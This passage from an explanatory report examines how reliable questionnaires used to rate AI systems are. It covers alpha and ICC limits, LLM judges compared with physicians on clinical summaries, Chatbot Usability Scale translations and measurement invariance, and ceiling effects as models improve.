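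Alpha doesn't show whether the scores are correct, and the study has no human ratings to compare them with. Alpha rises when a developer makes six items more consistent, whether by improving them or by making them more alike. The researchers also changed what some dimensions mean. In version 4.2, they redefined Content Quality in terms of vocabulary, discourse and register, but their list of its accepted items still includes factual accuracy and completeness. Readers therefore can't tell which of these the scale measures, even if its alpha is above 0.80.

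One Hallucination Control item shows how this kind of revision can push a scale away from its subject. The first five items are mostly about careful wording, such as whether a response marks its uncertainty and separates speculation from fact. In version 4.5, the sixth item was about whether a response attributes its claims to sources. Its loading was only 0.169, and it correlated at −0.218 with the first item among responses to complex scenarios. Doleh and colleagues concluded that citing sources and expressing uncertainty are different behaviors.

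This finding is useful because a response can hedge politely and still invent its references. The researchers could have given sources their own scale, but they redesigned the item twice more to fit with the other five, and its loading went to −0.074 and then to 0.315. They kept it with a warning, which was better than deleting it to improve the figures. Hallucination Control still mainly measures how carefully a response is worded.

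The model fit is also worse than the paper's conclusion suggests. In version 4.5, the RMSEA, which measures how poorly a factor model fits the data, ranged from 0.106 to 0.228. The study's limit was 0.08, and no dimension met it in the final version either. Doleh and colleagues attribute this to small models and large samples.

The explanation that small models inflate RMSEA is partly right. RMSEA divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom, and a one-factor model of six items has only nine, so a single pair of overlapping items can raise it considerably. But this explanation is weaker when the sample is large. If the one-factor model were exactly right and the scores normally distributed, 2,193 responses would give an RMSEA above 0.023 only about one time in 40. With 100 responses, that threshold would be 0.106, the lowest value in the table. Scores bunched near 5 can inflate RMSEA somewhat,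 but probably not from 0.02 to 0.228. Some items evidently share variance beyond the common factor, and that shared error also raises alpha.

### One rater for everything

DeepSeek gave all six scores for a dimension together. A language model writes its output in sequence, so each score depends partly on the ones before it. This can create the same kind of halo effect as a user's general liking for a chatbot. If six items correlate at 0.2 when the model scores each in a separate conversation, and at 0.4 when it scores them together, alpha rises from 0.60 to 0.80 although neither the items nor the responses being rated have changed.

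The low alphas in the first round show that DeepSeek did not simply repeat one score six times, so the halo effect can't explain everything. The researchers could measure the effect by having the model score a few hundred responses one item at a time and recalculating alpha.

Alpha also can't reveal a single rater's preferences for particular systems, because they affect every item and so count as true differences between systems. In the generalizability theory example above, the variance was 0.10 for systems, 0.12 for raters' preferences, and 0.08 and 0.40 for the two remaining sources of error. With one rater and six items, the expected alpha is (0.10 + 0.12)/(0.10 + 0.12 + 0.48/6), or 0.73, but real differences between systems account for only 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, of the variance. A second model as rater would help to expose the first rater's preferences, as long as it did not share them.

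MAAC's alphas also do not show whether the form can distinguish between AI systems. Each row of data was one response, and the responses came from scenarios of different difficulty. In the first round, difficulty accounted for 41% of the variance in Knowledge Transfer, the dimension with the highest alpha, so much of that alpha came from differences between tasks. Doleh and colleagues left the comparison of several AI systems to later work.

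They treat the effect of difficulty as evidence in favor of the form, because it shows that the scores respond to task complexity. But the average over all dimensions rose with difficulty, from 4.12 for simple scenarios to 4.30 for moderate ones and 4.48 for complex ones, although harder problems would normally lead to worse answers. Harder scenarios may have produced longer and more elaborate responses, which DeepSeek scored more generously.

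### AI judges and physicians on PDSQI-9

AI judges that rate clinical summaries are easier to check, because physicians have already rated the same summaries. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested several models on the 200 summaries from the PDSQI-9 study, using 160 for development and 40 for the test. Like the physicians, each model received the patient's notes, the summary, the intended reader's specialty and the scoring instructions. The researchers ran each single-model judge seven times and compared its median score with the physicians' median.

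The best judge was GPT-o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model whose instructions included five scored examples. It took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per evaluation, compared with ten minutes and about $50 for a physician. The fourth column below gives the reliability of a single rater, calculated from the ICC.

| Judge | Difference from physicians, median (middle half) | ICC | One rater, from the ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
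|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-mini, five examples | 0 (0 to +1) | 0.818 | 0.69 | 0.677 |
| Several GPT-o3-mini agents in discussion | 0 (−1 to +1) | 0.768 | 0.62 | 0.623 |
| Mixtral 8×22B, no examples | +1 (0 to +1) | 0.733 | 0.58 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0 (0 to +1) | 0.730 | 0.57 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0 (−2 to +1) | 0.332 | 0.20 | 0.151 |

The headline ICC of 0.818 is the consistency form for an average of raters. The two "raters" here were the physicians' median and the model's median, so 0.818 is the reliability of the average of those two medians. The single-rater figure of 0.69 is more relevant to a hospital that wants to use the model in place of physicians. That figure is respectable compared with other studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between judge models and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69.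 The lowest came mostly from open-ended counseling and from ratings of clinical text on several dimensions.

A consistency ICC also does not measure how lenient a judge is. Mixtral and GPT-4o have almost the same ICC, but Mixtral typically scored a point higher than the physicians, and its Krippendorff's alpha is much lower. GPT-o3-mini tended to match the physicians or score a point above them. Leniency matters little for ranking summaries, but a hospital that requires an average of at least 4 would accept some products that physicians would reject if it used a lenient judge.

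The 95% interval around the best ICC, 0.772 to 0.854, is consistent with a table of about 320 rows, one for each of the 8 five-point attributes in each of the 40 summaries. With one row per summary, the interval would be about 0.66 to 0.90. If the table did have a row for each attribute, differences between attributes probably raised this ICC and may have raised the physicians' ICC too. Calculating a separate ICC for each attribute would avoid this problem.

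*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends such separate checks. It cites Williams and colleagues, who compared five judge models with clinicians on eleven criteria and found that even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped only a little.

Discussion between models did not help on PDSQI-9 either. On one summary, the physicians' median score for organization was 3, and GPT-o3-mini working alone also gave a 3. When two GPT-o3-mini agents discussed it, one told to score high and the other low, both gave a 5, and the model in charge of the discussion accepted that score. Running each single judge seven times probably added little as well. The researchers list a setting for GPT-o3-mini that removes nearly all randomness from the output, so the seven runs were probably nearly identical.

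The researchers also replaced each physician in turn with the judge and found no significant change in the panel's ICC (p > 0.3). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one member has little influence on a panel of seven. If physicians' scores correlate with one another at 0.57, a panel of seven has an ICC of about 0.90. Replacing one physician with a judge whose scores correlate with the others' at only 0.40 would lower it to about 0.88.

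### When the judge shares the system's mistakes

GPT-4o wrote some of the summaries and was also one of the judges, so it might have favored its own work. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* found no sign of this. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians about equally well whichever model had written the summary. When judging its own summaries, it scored 55% of the attributes at least a point lower than Mixtral 8×22B did, but this proves little because Mixtral was a lenient judge in general. The paper does not compare how the judge and the physicians would have ranked the three models that wrote the summaries, which a buyer would need to know.

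There is evidence that AI judges distort such rankings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to mark other models' answers and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. This happens because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model. For example, a judge that has learned an outdated drug dose will approve summaries that repeat that dose.

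A buyer can correct for this by having physicians rate some of each vendor's summaries and measuring how far the judge's scores depart from theirs. Suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and correlate at 0.69. The differences between them then have a standard deviation of about 0.63. Physicians would have to rate about 70 summaries from each vendor to have 80% power to detect a bias of 0.3 points in favor of one vendor. Comparing the vendors by physicians' ratings alone would take 112 from each, so using the judge reduces the number of summaries physicians rate by less than half.

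## Whether a validation carries over to other languages and newer AI systems

A questionnaire is called "validated" when its developers have gathered evidence for it under particular conditions. Alpha and the ICC describe one set of scores that certain people gave to certain systems in one language. The same items can produce different values with other people, systems or languages, so anyone who reuses a questionnaire has to check whether the original evidence covers the new use.

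The Chatbot Usability Scale (BUS) is a good test case because researchers have given nearly the same items to people in eight languages, over a period when chatbots changed a great deal.

### From 42 items to 11

In *The Chatbot Usability Scale*, Borsci, Malizia and colleagues (2021) developed a questionnaire for customer-service chatbots, such as one that tells train passengers what luggage storage costs. They started from a published list of 38 chatbot qualities and a literature review, which gave them 27 attributes that a user could notice. After surveying 29 designers and users and holding focus groups with 16 people, they had 14 attributes with three items each. Then 96 volunteers each tried five of ten chatbots. From the 385 usable questionnaires, the team selected 15 of the 42 items, grouped into five factors: access to the chatbot, quality of its functions, quality of the conversation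 and information, privacy, and response time.

In the later confirmatory study, Borsci and colleagues dropped four more items, which left BUS-11. The four had loadings between 0.61 and 0.66, above the team's minimum of 0.60, but the model fitted better without them (the CFI rose from 0.924 to 0.945). Alpha barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89.

One of the four was "I was immediately made aware of what information the chatbot can give me". It was the item closest to a suggestion from a designer in the survey, who wanted chatbots to say when they are unsure of an answer. BUS-11 has no item on this, although it matters a great deal for language models, which can invent facts.

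Based on the survey and focus groups, the developers also left out personality, enjoyment, breadth of knowledge and sensitivity to the user's mood. This was sensible for a luggage inquiry, but people who talk to ChatGPT every day may care about all four. The developers thought personality and enjoyment could matter for chatbots that people use over a long period.

### Six studies of one scale

Four later studies tested BUS-11 in other languages. *Ciao AI* (Borsci, Prati and colleagues, 2023) describes an Italian adaptation, and *Unleashing the potential of Turkish chatbots* (Aktaş, Şişman and Borsci, 2025) describes a Turkish one. *Оценка удобства использования чат-ботов* ("Evaluating chatbot usability"; Rafikova and Voronin, 2025) presents a Russian version, and *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users* (2026) presents a Chinese one.

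| Version | Respondents | Questionnaires | Chatbots | Alpha | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pilot, 15 items | 96 | 385 | 10 | 0.87 | 5 |
| English, German, Dutch and Spanish | 209 | 1,292 | 26 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Italian | 340 | 1,360 | 10 | 0.92 | 5 |
| Turkish | 199 | 557 | 7 | 0.92 | 5 |
| Russian | 207 | 207 | Mostly ChatGPT | 0.81 | 3, from nine items |
| Chinese | 214 | 438 | 10 | 0.92 | 3, plus two single items |

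The last column exaggerates the differences. Privacy and response time are "factors" of one item each, so a researcher who sets them aside has three factors left. The Chinese researchers set them aside before their factor analysis, so it couldn't have found five factors. Its result therefore doesn't support their suggestion that Chinese users distinguish fewer aspects of usability.

In the Russian answers, the 11 items fell into the same five groups as in the original. A confirmatory analysis then rejected the five-factor model, but the published result looks like a computing error. It lists 66 degrees of freedom, and this model should have 36. Eleven items have 66 variances and covariances, so the model would have 66 degrees of freedom if the software had estimated no parameters. Without the two single-item factors, a three-factor model fitted passably (CFI 0.944, RMSEA 0.079).

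The distinction between the chatbot's functions and its conversation is less well supported. These two factors correlate at 0.94 in the Turkish data, so a designer learns little by scoring them separately.

The alphas and the factor analysis reported for the Chinese version can't both describe the same answers. The three factors have alphas of 0.79, 0.91 and 0.93 for two, three and four items, which correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.65, 0.77 and 0.77. With correlations that strong, three factors would explain at least 83% of the variance in the nine items, but the paper reports 56%. Until the researchers explain the gap, neither result is strong evidence for the Chinese version.

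### Why the Russian alpha is lower

The Russian alpha of 0.81 may reflect the chatbots people rated rather than a worse translation. Russian respondents rated generative chatbots they already used, and 183 of the 207 had used ChatGPT. The Chinese study assigned each person three of ten systems, ranging from a bank's help desk to Kimi, a language-model assistant. Scores vary more when people are assigned such different chatbots than when they rate ones they chose themselves.

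Scores varied less in the Russian study than in the Chinese one, which could account for more than half of the gap between their reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.92. The average score per questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.58 in the Russian study and about 0.74 in the Chinese study, as calculated from its item statistics. The Russian error variance is (1 − 0.81) × 0.58², or 0.064. If the error stayed the same and the scores spread as widely as the Chinese ones, reliability would be 1 − 0.064/0.74², or about 0.88.

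The Russian paper also incorrectly lists a standardized alpha of 0.94, which would put the Russian version level with the others. The formula needs the average correlation between items, but the paper uses 0.59, which is the average correlation between the items and the total score. Because the first factor explains 36% of the variance, the average correlation between items can be at most 0.30, and standardized alpha at most 0.82.

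Рафикова and Воронин suggest that Russian users put more weight on dialogue and Europeans more on access. Their evidence is that the conversation factor explained the most variance, but that factor also has the most items. They also suggest that the type of chatbot could explain the difference, which seems at least as likely because the European respondents rated customer-service bots.

Their study includes a second measurement, which the Chinese one lacks. One to two months later, 98 respondents filled in the form again, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.83. People who liked their chatbot more than others did mostly still liked it more. This is evidence that opinions were stable, but not that BUS-11 would rank several chatbots the same way twice.

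### Measurement invariance

Suppose a hotel chain's chatbot averages 4.1 in Spain and 3.8 in Germany. The chatbot may be worse in German, or the German items may be harder to agree with. *Measurement invariance* means that people with the same opinion of a chatbot give the same answers, apart from random error, whichever group they belong to. To test it, researchers fit one factor model to both groups at once:

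item score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the expected score for a person whose opinion is at a fixed reference point. Researchers then require more of the model to be the same across groups at each step.

| Step | What the groups must share | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Correlations with other measures |
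| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The spread of observed scores |

By a common rule, the groups pass a step if the CFI falls by less than 0.01.

Alpha can't replace this test, because it uses only the answers within one group and ignores each item's average rating. The English accuracy item reads "I feel like the chatbot's responses were accurate", while the Russian version describes them as *always* accurate. If the extra word lowers everyone's rating of that item by one point, alpha stays the same, but the average of the four-item information factor falls by 0.25.

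Alpha can also be the same in two countries even when the items group differently. Suppose four items ask whether a chatbot is clear, easy to follow, accurate and useful. In one country, "clear" and "easy to follow" correlate at 0.7, as do "accurate" and "useful", and all other pairs correlate at 0.3. In another country, the pairs that correlate at 0.7 are "clear" with "accurate" and "easy to follow" with "useful", and the rest correlate at 0.3. The standardized alpha of the four items is 0.75 in both countries, but a clarity score from the first two items has an alpha of 0.82 in the first country and 0.46 in the second.

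None of the BUS studies in the table tested invariance between two languages. The confirmatory study compared average scores in English, German, Dutch and Spanish on a subset of 503 questionnaires about five chatbots, and found no significant difference. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an invariance test, because scores on two differently worded items can shift in opposite directions without changing the average.

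The Italian study's invariance test compared two Italian wordings of the first item, "The chatbot function was easily detectable". One version added an example about changing the chatbot's settings. The two versions passed every step of the test, although people who saw the example rated the item about six percentage points lower. A shift in one of 11 items barely affects the fit of the whole model, but it lowered the two-item access score by three points. The Turkish and Chinese versions include similar examples and the original English one doesn't, so their access scores aren't strictly comparable with the English scores.

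In the Turkish study, Aktaş and colleagues checked whether people had used the chatbot by telling them to say goodbye to it and then asking how it had replied. Only 242 of the 557 respondents answered correctly. The five-factor model fitted the ratings of the others almost as well (CFI 0.997, compared with 0.999), which the researchers take as a sign that the scale is robust. It may also mean that similarly worded items are enough to produce the factors, even when people remember little of the conversation.

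### When the systems improve

Unlike translation, progress in AI can lower reliability without changing the form. In the earlier example of alpha over raters, three physicians scored five AI-written answers. Suppose newer models write answers that every physician would rate two or three points higher, but the scale still stops at 5.

| Answer | Original scores | Two points better | Three points better |
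|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| C | 3, 2, 4 | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| D | 2, 3, 2 | 4, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 5 |
| E | 1, 2, 2 | 3, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 5 |
| Average | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.93 |
| Alpha over raters | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| r_WG | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The physicians' opinions differ exactly as much as before, so alpha would still be 0.90 on a scale with no upper limit. The limit at 5 hides the differences, which is called a *ceiling effect*. In the last column, only one score is below 5, so only one physician's ratings show any difference between answers.

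The bottom row shows r_WG, another measure of agreement. For each answer, it equals 1 − s²/2, where s² is the variance among the raters and 2 is the variance they would have if they picked from the five points at random. r_WG rises while alpha falls sharply because raters who all give a 5 agree perfectly, so a team that reported only r_WG would think its form was getting better.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used r_WG to measure agreement among specialists rating an AI scribe, a program that drafts a medical note from the recording of a visit. The specialists compared its notes on 97 visits with notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings. In all five specialties, they agreed most on the fairness item, with values from 0.92 to 1.00. The AI notes averaged 4.83 on that item and the physicians' notes 4.82, so the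 item doesn't help in choosing between them.

Over all ten scored items, the physicians' notes averaged 4.25 and the AI notes 4.20. The averages were close because the AI notes scored 0.43 points higher for thoroughness but 0.67 points lower for succinctness. When evaluators chose directly between the two notes, they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%. A direct comparison can therefore reveal a preference that doesn't show up in averages above 4, although it doesn't explain the preference.

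Ceiling effects are already common. Scores on MAAC's Tool Execution scale and PDSQI-9's Comprehensible attribute were bunched near 5. Scores in the Russian BUS study also tended toward the top of the scale, especially on the items about access, clear answers and speed.

An item at the ceiling can still be useful as a minimum standard. If every product scores 5 for clarity, the item can be used to spot a new product that falls short, but it shouldn't count toward a ranking. To separate the products again, researchers can set harder tasks or describe the top points of the scale more strictly. Stricter descriptions create a new item, so the old reliability figures no longer apply.

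### When the systems fail in new ways

PDQI-9, the form from which PDSQI-9 was developed, is a good instrument but is incomplete for summaries written by a language model. Its developers validated it on admission notes in internal medicine, and its nine attributes are up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. A colleague who doubts a statement in a physician's note can ask the physician where it came from, but a language model may have invented the statement. PDSQI-9 therefore adds the attribute Cited, which covers whether a summary's citations are present and appropriate.

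The other new attribute covers stigmatizing language, which isn't unique to AI, since a model can copy it from the notes it summarizes. The old form lacked this attribute, which was a gap even for rating human authors.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* treats the two removed attributes as parts of others, with "up-to-date" under Organized and "consistency" under Synthesized. But the definition of Organized covers structure and the patient's clinical course and doesn't mention recent results. A tidy summary that leaves out yesterday's blood test might lose points for Thorough, but no definition includes a check for recent results. Contradictions now fall under Synthesized, and the physicians agreed less on that attribute than on any other except Comprehensible.

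Other teams have also changed PDQI-9. Palm and colleagues dropped "up-to-date", added items on fairness and on whether the note suits the specialty, and asked separately whether any inaccuracies were invented. That last question let them measure hallucinations, which they found in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* describes a Dutch version without "up-to-date" and "synthesized". For summaries in Arabic, *Democratizing cost-effective, agentic artificial intelligence to multilingual medical summarization through knowledge distillation* adds three items on language, including one on cultural competence, to a ten-item version.

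Total scores from these versions can look comparable when they aren't. The total runs from 9 to 45 in both *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* and *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, but the first uses the original nine attributes and the second replaces "up-to-date" with "free of hallucinations". A note with outdated results but no invented content could score differently on the two. Both papers call PDQI-9 validated, but that validation applies to the original nine items and the notes its developers tested.

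### When to repeat the work

Experts should review a questionnaire again when its content may no longer fit. The clearest case is using it for another kind of system, such as applying BUS-11, a customer-service scale, to general assistants. Experts should also review it when incident reports or raters' comments describe a failure that no item covers, when anyone adds, removes or rewords an item, or when it is translated for use under different laws. For example, the privacy item in the Turkish version refers to Turkey's data protection law. Some Chinese respondents were also unsure what the privacy item was asking.

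A new reliability study is due when the form goes to a new group of raters, into a new language or to systems whose scores spread differently. The spread is easy to monitor, because every use of the form produces it. If the errors stay the same size:

new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) × old variance / new variance

If error variance stays constant, a scale with a reliability of 0.87 falls below 0.70 when its score variance drops to 43% of the original, a fall of about a third in the standard deviation. Such a drop is only a warning sign, because errors also shrink near the ceiling and reliability may then fall less than the formula predicts. In the physicians' example, the formula predicts 0.54 after the two-point improvement, but alpha was 0.75.

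Nobody can repeat a study as large as the PDSQI-9 validation for every new model. Palm and colleagues described their notes from October 2024 as already somewhat outdated when they published a year later. They consider their procedure more lasting than their scores. Aktaş and colleagues call for continued research to update BUS-11 as technology and expectations change.

A routine that takes less work is to have the usual raters score a few dozen outputs from the new model, mixed with outputs from the old one, without telling them which is which. The researchers can then check how much the scores on each item vary, what share are top scores, and which problems the raters mention that the form doesn't cover. With a few hundred ratings of each model, they can also run an invariance test that compares ratings of the old and new models instead of ratings by speakers of two languages.
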